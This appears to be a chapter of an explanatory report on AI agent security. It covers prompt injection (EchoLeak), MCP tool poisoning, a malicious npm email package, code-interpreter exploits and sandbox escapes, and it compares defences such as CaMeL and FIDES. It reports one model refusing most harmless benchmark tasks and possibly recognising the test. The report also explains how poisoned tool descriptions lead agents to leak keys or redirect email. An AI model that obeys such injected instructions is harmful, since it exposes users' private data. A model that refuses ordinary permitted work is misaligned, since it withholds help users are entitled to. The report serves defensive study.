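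Sources disagree about how new the attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, though the only thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations. Willison (2025), writing on the day of the disclosure, called it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower claim, which is easier to defend, that EchoLeak lacked the restrictions of earlier attacks. Those attacks either required the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or document, or let the attacker steal only certain data.

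### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

EchoLeak needed all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to send information out.

Suppose a law firm's AI assistant can read client files, read incoming email and send email. An outsider emails the firm a hidden instruction to send the file on a pending merger to an address the outsider chose. Suppose also, as the worst case, that the model obeys every instruction it reads.

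If the firm removes the client files and lets the assistant read only the current email and the firm's public brochure, the assistant still follows an attacker's instructions, but it has no merger file to send. It can still answer enquiries about opening hours, but it can no longer answer lawyers' questions about their cases, which is probably what the firm bought it to do.

The firm could instead let the model read client files but not outside email, which would keep the instruction from reaching it. The lawyers would then lose help with most of their correspondence, since most of it comes from outside. The block is also hard to maintain, because a colleague who saves the email to the case folder makes the instruction readable to the model again.

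If the outgoing channel is removed, the assistant can still read everything. The model still obeys the outsider and writes the merger details into a draft, but only the lawyer sees it. She now has to send every message herself, and the assistant cannot open web pages or show images from other sites. It is hard to find every outgoing channel. Copilot could not send email on its own, but the data left through an image on a chat page. Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, notes that whether the model calls a tool can itself leak one bit of information if the attacker can observe the effect.

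A common compromise is to keep the channel and have a person approve each use of it. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, for instance, but the user has to send it. This works as long as the user reads the draft and checks the recipient.

The three-part condition applies only to data theft. An outsider can get an assistant to delete a file or pay a false invoice even if the assistant has no access to private data and no way to send information out. The assistant only has to read untrusted content and have a tool that can do the damage.

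### Making the model harder to fool

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. It prefers deterministic defences where possible, but says that detecting every injection with certainty is an unsolved research problem.

Microsoft's main probabilistic defences against prompt injection include Spotlighting and Prompt Shields. Spotlighting marks outside content so that the model can tell it from the user's request. The software puts random delimiters around the content, inserts a special character between all the words, or encodes the whole passage, and the developer instructs the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Prompt Shields is a classifier trained on known injection techniques. Developers can also train the model to give instructions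 in retrieved content less authority than the user's.

Researchers often measure the results on AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings (office work, banking, Slack and travel) and 35 attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send a malicious link. They plant an injection in the data that the agent's tools return, then record whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 949 cases.

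Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran all 949 on five models in October 2026. They split each agent into an orchestrator and two to four subagents, which made little difference to how many ordinary tasks the models completed. These are their results for agents that relied on the model alone to resist:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
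| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |

The two newest models resisted far better than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. But attacks can also fail for reasons other than resistance. Flash Lite failed most of its ordinary tasks, so it was probably bad at carrying out the attacker's tasks too. Fable 5 often refused to work at all. Peters-Gill and colleagues counted refusals on 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, though this figure presumably covers more than the undefended runs. They suggest that the model may have recognised the benchmark as a security test.

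An attacker also gets more than one attempt. Fable 5 failed in 14 of the 949 cases. If every attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 messages would succeed at least once 78% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate extends to 0.4%, and at that rate at least one of 100 messages would succeed 33% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one wording may resist similar ones, but an attacker can learn from each failure and change the wording. When Microsoft ran a public competition to break such defences, more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 prompts, or roughly 460 each.

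The benchmark's attacks were fixed in advance and not tailored to these models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking GPT-5.5's result of zero as proof of general immunity, because adaptive attacks have broken every leading model included in large-scale testing.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

The other approach assumes that injected text will sometimes fool the model and limits what can happen when it does. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

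Suppose a user writes, "Find Bob's address in the project channel and send him the budget." CaMeL gives a planning model this request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the data. The planner writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts Bob's address from the messages, fetches the budget and sends it to that address. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, then runs the program and makes the tool calls.

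Extracting an address from a conversation requires a language model, so the program calls a second, quarantined one. This model reads the messages but has no tools, and it can only return a value of the type the program specifies, here an email address. The interpreter stores the value without passing it to the planner.

Every value has labels that record where it came from and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small program that checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, then allows or blocks the call.

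Suppose somebody has planted a message in the channel. If it contains an instruction to send the password file too, nothing happens, because the planner never sees the message and the program has no such step. If it gives a false address for Bob, the quarantined model may well return that address. The fixed plan doesn't prevent this, because sending the budget is part of the plan. A policy that allows only employees to receive the budget would block an address outside the company, but not the address of the wrong colleague. A stricter policy could block any address taken from the channel, but that would include Bob's real one.

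The combination stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that with CaMeL protecting each agent but no policies enabled, the attack success rate fell to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and zero for the other three models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 629 cases.

How much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness varies a great deal from one test to another. In the *SecureClaw* run, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while the *SecureClaw* researchers' own system completed 59. Undefended agents in the Peters-Gill study completed 75% of the same tasks with GPT-4.1 and 89% with GPT-5.5. The comparison between the two studies is rough because their setups differed and the *SecureClaw* researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to test it against their system. Peters-Gill and colleagues made a fairer comparison on AssetOpsBench,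 a set of professional tasks, by running the same models with and without CaMeL. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

The design itself causes some of this loss. The planner has to write code for data it has not seen, so developers must tell it the exact format of each tool's output in advance. An ordinary agent can look at the result and adjust. Stronger models lose less, presumably because they write better programs, but no planner can list the steps for "do what Anna asks in her email" without reading the email.

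Policies make CaMeL even less useful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but its usefulness collapsed. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model, whereas Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a success rate of only 0.5% without policies. The results probably differ because a fixed plan stops attacks that add an action but does little against those that corrupt the data in a planned action.

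Two other attacks succeeded because the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that would carry out whichever tool call the file named, so the file's author controlled the tools even though the plan was fixed. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independently built systems fail on much the same few cases, and argues that this is a limit of the whole approach. When a user tells an agent to follow a document's instructions, the document's label shows where the text came from but not whether the user would approve of those instructions.

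CaMeL would not have stopped EchoLeak automatically either. Its policies run before tool calls, but Copilot's data leaked when a browser displayed the answer. To prevent this, a developer would have to treat displaying an outside image as a tool call with its own policy. Even if no data leaks, a poisoned document can make the quarantined model return a false summary, which the user then reads.

### Later designs

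Microsoft released a related system, FIDES, in May 2026 as an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) explains the design. The model can still choose its next step after seeing each result, but the software allows or blocks that step. Each piece of content has one label for whether it is trusted and another for how confidential it is. The run takes on the most restrictive label of each kind from anything the model has read so far.

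Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. An attacker files a report containing an instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. The model may be fooled, and FIDES lets it read the file but then marks the run as private. Because the tool for posting comments is restricted to public material, FIDES blocks the post or asks a person to approve it. To guard against sabotage, which the three-part condition leaves out, FIDES can also block tools that change files once the agent has read anything untrusted.

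FIDES relies on developers to label tools correctly. If a developer forgets to label a tool, FIDES treats that tool's output as trusted and public. Once the agent has read one outsider's bug report, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the report, so an agent that deals with outsiders all day will often have to ask for approval.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each tool call just before it runs, comparing what the call would do with what the user's request authorises. On eight benchmarks, the system lost at most three percentage points of usefulness compared with an undefended agent. It had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons. An adaptive search for attacks failed on all 30 targets, but with so few targets the true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

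Those figures are much better than CaMeL's, but the guarantee is weaker. Li and colleagues proved their security results for a strict version of the system but ran all their experiments on a looser one, which can restore a call that part of the system has blocked. The system's search for leaked secrets also recognises only exact copies and certain encodings, so it misses paraphrases and translations.

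Peters-Gill and colleagues address a different weakness, which arises when agents pass work to one another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database had no effect on the first two agents. But the orchestrator pasted the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and hides the data from the receiving agent's planner. No attack succeeded against it in any of the 949 cases on any of the five models. On AssetOpsBench, it lowered usefulness by another 3.2 points on average.

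Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect because much of the information they need is in the screen image. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the same separation to these agents, which then use 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, or 6.57 times as many when extra models cross-check what is on the screen. Even with these checks, an attack that altered the page's pixels succeeded, and the extra models could not reliably tell fake cookie notices from real ones without also flagging harmless pages.

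### Assistants and attackers in 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published separate attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One team, at Manifold Security, examined Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks a button, but it did not check that the click came from a person. Any other extension in the same browser could therefore start one of these tasks and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

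In this case, the model received what looked like a legitimate request from its user, so even a model that resisted every injection would have complied. The fault was in the ordinary software that determines who the user is. More training or a CaMeL-style planner would not have fixed it, because both defenses rely on the user's request being trustworthy.

Another of the July attacks worked through poisoned memory. Many assistants now store notes between conversations, so an instruction can take effect long after the model read it. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example in a warning about "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. A finance chief clicks one on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a particular supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions. The survey by Jing and colleagues also covers research in which attackers used poisoned memory to steal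 data later. A designer relying on the three-part condition therefore has to keep outside content and private files separate in memory as well as in conversations, or label the memory as FIDES does.

Evidence that real attackers use indirect prompt injection is growing. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was among the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerabilities reported to the company. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite research that found injected instructions on public web pages, and *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. None of this shows how often the attacks succeed. The victim of a theft like EchoLeak would see an ordinary-looking answer and perhaps a missing image, so few reported thefts would be weak evidence that few had happened.

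## Tool descriptions and packages in the Model Context Protocol

Copilot had to retrieve the EchoLeak email before the attack could work. A malicious tool can reach the model more directly, because the model reads the description of every available tool before it calls any. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits, a fourfold increase since the start of the year.

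### How a tool reaches the model

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It runs one client for each server it uses, and the client manages the connection to that server. A server is a program that offers tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox or querying a database. Some servers run on a company's machines, and the host reaches them over the internet. Others are packages that the user downloads and the host starts on the user's computer.

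The client requests a list of the server's tools. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, each entry has a name, a schema for the tool's arguments and usually a description in ordinary language. The host adds these to the model's context window. When the model writes a tool call, the client passes it to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

The server's author writes each tool's description, and the model reads it in every conversation, even if the user never needs the tool. If a user connects a calculator from an unknown developer and an email tool from a trusted company, the model reads both descriptions together. A sentence about email in the calculator's description can then change how the model uses the email tool.

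### Hostile instructions in a description

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this problem "tool poisoning" and demonstrated it on Cursor that April. In the first experiment, a malicious server offered a tool that added two numbers and hid instructions in the tool's description. When the user asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read a file that typically holds passwords for other MCP servers, along with a private key for logging in to other computers. It then passed both to the tool in an extra argument. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the dialog didn't show the whole argument, so the user couldn't see the key.

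The second experiment used two servers, a trusted one for sending email and a malicious one with another tool for adding numbers. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. The attack did not require the agent to call the adding tool, so an approval dialog for that tool could not have prevented it. The only visible sign was the recipient's address in the email call.

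Both attacks were demonstrations with no real victims. Invariant Labs sells protection for agents, and it recommended its own product among the remedies. It also recommended showing users the full description, and having the client store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each description and check that it still matches. The hash check addresses a related problem, in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it.

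### The package that copied every email

A tool's code can also change while its description stays the same. Postmark, which delivers email for other companies' software, had an official MCP server on GitHub but had not published it on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. According to The Hacker News (2025), a developer uploaded a copy to npm under the same name, postmark-mcp, on September 15, 2025. Version 1.0.16, released two days later, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package.

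The model could not have detected the theft, because it called an email tool with the right recipient and got a normal reply. CaMeL's policies would not have caught it either, because they check a call's arguments before the call runs, and the server added the extra recipient afterwards. Checking a hash of the tool's description would also have missed it. Users who had pinned the package to an earlier version would have been safe, at least until they upgraded.

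Koi, the security firm that found the malicious line, guessed that about 300 organisations were together leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total, which probably includes repeat and automated ones. By its dates, the package's fifteen clean versions all came out within about two days, though Koi says the tool became part of developers' daily routine over those versions. This looks more like impersonation than a trusted tool that turned malicious. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but that didn't protect people who had already installed it.

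A malicious package can do harm even if no agent ever uses it. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes an npm package that imitated the official MCP server for the Postgres database. The package sent information about the computer to an outside address as soon as somebody installed it.

### Ordinary software flaws

Servers and clients also have ordinary software bugs. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported a weakness in how MCP's official developer kits start local servers. According to Tom's Hardware, user input could become part of a command on the computer without being checked, and products built with the kits inherited the problem. One was the code editor Windsurf, whose vulnerability is catalogued as CVE-2026-30615. A visit to a malicious website could make Windsurf run an attacker's commands on the user's computer without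 asking for approval.

Access tokens let one program use another on a person's behalf. Security guidance from the Model Context Protocol project warns that some servers don't check whether a token was meant for them, so an attacker who has a token for one service could use it to get into another.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an examination of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, in which 7.2% had general security flaws and 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning. These figures give a rough indication of how common the problems are.

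### How often poisoned descriptions work

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoned descriptions on a larger scale. The researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and built 1,348 test cases, which language models drafted and the researchers checked by hand. In each case, they added a poisoned tool to a server's real ones, gave the agent a harmless request such as creating a file, and recorded which tool call it wrote. An attack succeeded if the agent called one of the legitimate tools to do what the attacker wanted.

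Across 20 model settings, 36.5% of attacks succeeded on average. OpenAI's o1-mini was the most vulnerable at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9%. The rate was 34.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.1% for a mid-sized Qwen3 model with reasoning turned off. Attacks that altered one detail of an action the user had requested, such as an email's recipient, worked 46.7% of the time. The two kinds that made the agent take an unrelated action worked 36.7% and 26.7% of the time. Agents seldom recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the agent had usually just ignored the instruction.

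Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. Reasoning provides good evidence for this, since it raised the attacks' success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in all four sizes of Qwen3. The evidence on size is mixed. With reasoning on, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was more vulnerable than the 8-billion one, but the 14-billion model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one, and the 235-billion model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one.

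The researchers also took malicious instructions from an older benchmark, which plants them in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. On one Qwen3 model, these instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks designed for tool descriptions. A model's resistance to one kind of injection is weak evidence of its resistance to the other. For instance, GPT-5.5's score of zero successful attacks on AgentDojo does not show how it would handle a poisoned description.

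In practice, a user might have refused some of the calls that MCPTox counted as successes. However, Wang and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to particular defences, and *MCP-ITP* (2026) has since automated how poisoned tools are produced. All the models tested in MCPTox date from 2025 or earlier.

### Seven applications under attack

Huang and colleagues tested MCP applications instead of models alone. They first listed 57 threats to MCP systems and scored each out of 50 by adding ratings for damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of people affected and ease of discovery. They chose tool poisoning for their experiments because it scored 46.5, though the scores are their own judgements.

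In November 2025, researchers connected seven applications to a malicious server and tried four attacks: reading sensitive files, secretly logging the user's activity, creating a deceptive link, and running a script from the internet. They rated an attack as partly successful if it went ahead with warnings or limits.

| Application | Model | Blocked | Partly succeeded | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
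| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cursor | Several, by default | 0 | 0 | 4 |

No application blocked every attack. When the user added a server, five of the seven did not check its tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly. The results don't really support Huang and colleagues' claim that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. The three applications that used only Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the same totals, although a different attack partly succeeded on each. Cursor did far worse, but it could choose among several models, so either the application or the model might explain the difference.

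Some of the individual results are also hard to interpret. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the deceptive-link test because they run in a text terminal that cannot display such links. Cursor and Cline ran the internet script only when explicitly told to, which is less alarming than running one during an unrelated task. The researchers did not test sandboxing and based their comparison of it on the applications' documentation.

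Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused many of these attacks, while about a third of the MCPTox attacks worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier the same year. This may mean newer models resist such attacks better, but four attacks are too few to compare with MCPTox's 1,348. Neither study included models released in 2026.

### When a tool's files disagree with one another

One way to look for dangerous tools is to check whether their documentation matches their code. *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines how much such mismatches matter in skills, which are folders of instructions, scripts and settings that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. For example, the documentation for one chart-drawing skill gives version 6 of a software library in one place and version 7.9.0 in another.

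The researchers confirmed 1,182 inconsistencies in 575 skills. About two-thirds of the skills had at least one, including 64.4% of those written for a benchmark under more controlled conditions. They then built 49 tasks, each around a single inconsistency, and ran three models on each task without the skill, with the original skill and with a repaired version, for a total of 441 runs.

Repairing the skill raised the average score by 0.136 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.085 for Qwen3.6-35B and only 0.023 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents read the skill in 97.1% of runs, so the differences did not come from some models overlooking the faulty material. Following an inconsistency in the skill led Haiku to fail in 30% of runs and DeepSeek in 12%. DeepSeek recovered in 56% of the runs in which it encountered an inconsistency.

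Fan and colleagues conclude that the number of inconsistencies in a skill poorly predicts how much harm it does when it runs. Their experiment supports part of this conclusion, because the same fault hurt one model much more than another. It provides less evidence on whether skills with many faults do worse than skills with few, because each task isolated one fault. The faults were also accidental. In postmark-mcp, a single deliberate mismatch between what the tool was meant to do and what its code did exposed every email.

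### Who should enforce security

After OX Security reported the weakness in the developer kits, Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", according to Tom's Hardware. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that ARMO, another security firm, defended that position, arguing that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing any other package and that teams should vet both the same way. Patch Day Alert itself argues that a designer bears some responsibility when its default code spreads the same flaw through many products.

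MCP's maintainers have made a more general argument for leaving enforcement to others. A server can attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads data or can also delete it, and a client might skip the approval dialog for a read-only tool. But the server's author writes the hints and can lie. In a March post, the maintainers wrote that a guarantee against data theft has to come from network controls or sandboxing, and that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can use (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Willison had warned in April 2025 that combining MCP tools makes it easy to create the lethal trifecta.

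Critics want more protection built into the protocol. Invariant Labs regards the protocol's trust in tool descriptions as a fundamental flaw. Huang and colleagues propose signed tool definitions that nobody can change without registering the tool again, permissions limited to each tool, and isolated environments for running tools. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Mohiuddin writes that the specification has no binding security requirements. That is not true of the current text, which requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and clients to distrust hints from unknown servers. However, a malicious server can ignore these requirements.

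The proposed protections would have helped in only some of these cases. A host that required Postmark's signature on anything using its name would have rejected the fake package. But a developer can sign his own malicious update, and a poisoned description is just as harmful with a valid signature. A sandbox around the server would not have stopped Invariant Labs' first attack, because Cursor's own agent read the files and sent their contents to the server. It might not have stopped postmark-mcp either, since an email tool needs permission to send email. Authentication would have made little difference in either case because the users had chosen to connect the servers.

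The argument for central enforcement is strongest for OX's finding, because a safer default in the official kits would protect products whose developers never thought about the problem. ARMO's approach depends on every team handling the problem correctly on its own.

### What later versions changed

The March 2025 revision added the hints, and the June revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification let servers ask users for information during a task. The July 2026 version made larger changes to security. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) includes a rule that ties a client's credentials to the service that issued them, which should make stolen or misdirected credentials harder to reuse. The new version also bars servers from showing different tools on different connections, although they can still vary the list according to the user's permissions.

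The same version removed sessions, which had let a server remember a client from one request to the next. A shopping server, for instance, now returns an identifier for the user's basket, and the model must include it in each later call. The specification advises servers to check on every call that the user is allowed to use that basket. If a server doesn't require users to log in, anyone who obtains the identifier can use the basket. The identifier is also now in the context window, where injected instructions might get the model to reveal it. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the overhaul as moving critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

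Several protections remain optional. IntuitionLabs noted in September 2026 that servers still don't have to require authorization. The new version discourages use of Roots, a feature for telling a server which folders to work in, but Roots never prevented a server from opening other folders. The specification recommends but does not require that a person be able to refuse any tool call. A server may still change its tools, and it should notify clients that have asked for updates. The standard fields in a tool definition do not include a signature, so a client has to compare the old and new text to detect a changed description.

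The next version is due on March 30, 2027, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Some enforcement may come from operating systems instead. Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable* describes Microsoft's plan for a Windows registry of MCP servers, which would require signed code, declared permissions and security testing, and restrict silent changes to tool definitions.

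## Running code the model wrote: a hijacked analytics tool and a deleted database

A cautious user can read the fixed list of tools that an MCP server offers, but a code interpreter is a single tool that runs whatever program the model writes. Developers once had to set up a machine for this themselves, but Chua (2025) notes in *Running in CIRCLE?* that they can now turn on a ready-made interpreter from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Mistral by changing one setting.

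An interpreter gives a model exact arithmetic, which the PAL experiment showed is most useful when the numbers are long. It also lets the model analyse data that won't fit in its context window. For a table of two million sales, the model needs only the column names to write a few lines of code that total the sales by country. The result is easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning, because an analyst can read the program, run it again, or try it on a small table with a known answer. Someone still has to check it, since a correct calculation can answer the wrong question, for instance by counting cancelled orders as sales.

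Unless something limits the program, it can do anything the account running it can do, including reading password files, deleting data and contacting other computers.

### From a sales question to a command on the server

NVIDIA's red team attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the team made an internal analytics tool run a command on the computer that hosted it.

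Suppose an employee asks the tool which five countries had the highest sales. The tool first prompts the model to check that the question is on a permitted topic. It then extracts a description of the data and the type of chart, and passes the request to PandasAI, an open-source library. PandasAI has a language model write Python code to answer the question, scans the code for forbidden operations, and runs it. The tool did not isolate this code from the rest of the application.

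The red team wrote a request that passed the topic check, controlled what the tool extracted, and got the model to return the team's code instead of an analysis. That code got past PandasAI's scan and ran the team's chosen command on the host. Anyone who could ask the tool a question could have done the same, and that is normally a much larger group than the people allowed to run programs on the server.

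Filtering the question has the same weakness as the classifier that missed the EchoLeak email, because an attacker can word a hostile request in any way. It also doesn't stop a model from writing harmful code in response to an honest question.

Filtering the code looks more promising, because code has a strict grammar and a program can search it for dangerous functions, but a scan done before the code runs can miss what Python determines only at runtime. PandasAI allowed certain trusted packages, and those packages had loaded others that weren't on the trusted list, so generated code could reach dangerous functions through them. In one demonstration, the red team replaced the language model with a stand-in that always returned hostile code, then asked an ordinary question about sales. The scan let the code through, so making the model harder to fool would not have fixed the flaw.

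Patching one bypass at a time didn't work well either. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem in April 2023. NVIDIA reported more problems in June 2024, and the library's maintainers released a fix for its demonstration in July. That November, NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that got around the fix. The flaw received its catalogue number, CVE-2024-12366, in February 2025, more than 21 months after the first report. The maintainers also added an extension that runs the code in a container and a language model that checks whether code is safe, though NVIDIA thinks attackers can get past the language model as well.

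Restricting the language more strictly, as CaMeL does with Python, can work, but an analyst would lose many of the packages that make Python useful for data analysis. NVIDIA concludes that developers should treat generated code as untrusted and isolate each run, so that a successful attack affects only one user's session.

OpenAI designed Code Interpreter to stay secure even if the model broke its rules. In 2023 a user got GPT-4 to break six rules that, according to its own output, governed its sandbox, such as writing only to one folder. A developer who had worked on the feature replied that the security boundaries were "not inside the Python interpreter, and they're not in the model". The protection came from outside, for example from the lack of an internet connection. Users were free to look around the machine because it held nothing private. Some of the rules helped the model avoid damaging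 its own workspace, and the developer added that the model was a poor source of information about its own limits.

Each user had one sandbox, so two of a user's conversations could share files. The developer saw no security problem, but *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) cites research that describes this as a possible leak of sensitive information. Sharing is harmless as long as the user controls everything in both conversations. But if a file uploaded to one contains injected instructions, code the model writes there could read documents from the other.

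### What each kind of sandbox isolates

Sandboxes range from a cap on memory to a complete simulated computer. The main types differ in how much the code inside them shares with the host machine.

| Type | What the code gets | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Process limits | A cap on processor time, memory and file size | Files, network and operating system |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The operating system's kernel |
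| Virtual machine | Its own operating system on simulated hardware | The physical machine and the virtualisation software |
| WebAssembly | Its own block of memory and only the functions the host supplies | The program that runs it |

Process limits stop a runaway loop but not theft, since the code can open any file that its user account can. A container hides the host's files unless the operator shares them, but it uses the same kernel, the core of the operating system, as the host, so a kernel bug can let code escape. Code in a virtual machine has its own kernel and would also have to break the virtualisation software, which usually offers an attacker far fewer ways in. Virtual machines take longer to start and use more memory.

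WebAssembly is a program format developed for web browsers. WebAssembly code cannot open a file or a network connection unless the host supplies a function for doing so. It starts quickly enough for the host to run a fresh copy for every request. But developers have to compile packages specially for it, and some scientific software that analysts rely on doesn't run in it.

Operators often combine several of these. Rabin and colleagues ran their tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff runs each piece of untrusted code in a container under an ordinary user account, with limits on time and resources, read-only copies of the data, and almost no network access. It also uses gVisor, a layer between the code and the kernel that handles most of the code's requests itself, which makes kernel bugs harder to reach.

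Sandboxes, like other software, have flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), advisory ZDI-26-305, describes one in OpenAI's coding agent. If a developer used Codex on a project containing malicious JavaScript, the JavaScript could escape the sandbox and run with the developer's permissions, which on many laptops include access to keys for other systems.

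Zero Day Initiative, a vulnerability-reporting programme, reported the flaw to OpenAI in February 2026. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour by early April, then rejected the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty and said the flaw was not in the default Codex product. The advisory came out on April 28 without a fix and recommended only restricting use of the product. OpenAI's reply suggests that most users did not run the vulnerable component, but Zero Day Initiative does not say which configurations included it.

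### Testing the sandbox from the inside

Wrong settings are easier to test for than undiscovered flaws. Each of SandboxEval's 51 small Python tests tries something untrusted code might attempt, such as reading system information, changing files, contacting outside servers, filling the disk or shutting down the machine.

Dyff blocked every attempt at outside communication and every operation that Rabin and colleagues classed as dangerous. But code inside the sandbox could read the container's environment variables, which store configuration settings and included some keys and network addresses. This led to a review of whether the container needed them. When the researchers ran the tests directly on a laptop, every attempt at outside communication succeeded, as did the attempts to shut down the machine.

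To avoid damaging Dyff, the researchers replaced the riskiest actions with harmless checks. For example, if network access was blocked, they took that as evidence that a flood of web requests would fail. SandboxEval can show whether a sandbox has the settings its operator intended, but it would probably have missed the Codex flaw, because finding that flaw required searching for new ways out of the sandbox. Operators still have good reason to run such tests, especially of network access, because security tests of AI models reached real people and companies in July 2026.

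### Benchmarks that attack code interpreters

Chua's benchmark, CIRCLE, measures what models do when a user asks for a program that uses a lot of processor time, memory or disk space. Of its 1,260 prompts, 60 are direct and 1,200 include an innocent-sounding reason, such as calibrating a test server. Seven models from OpenAI and Google refused between 0.5% and 7.1% of the prompts. OpenAI's o4-mini refused most often but also completed the most tasks (70.2%).

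These refusal rates are less alarming than they look. One prompt asks for a million data objects and a report of the memory they use, which a programmer might want for legitimate reasons. Chua also kept the prompts within the normal resource limits of such interpreters to avoid causing harm. Refusing them would make a model more annoying and not much safer, because a cap on time and memory stops a runaway program whatever the user's motive. Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs timed out in 65.1% of cases, partly because Google stops them after 30 seconds, so in many of those cases the limit worked as intended.

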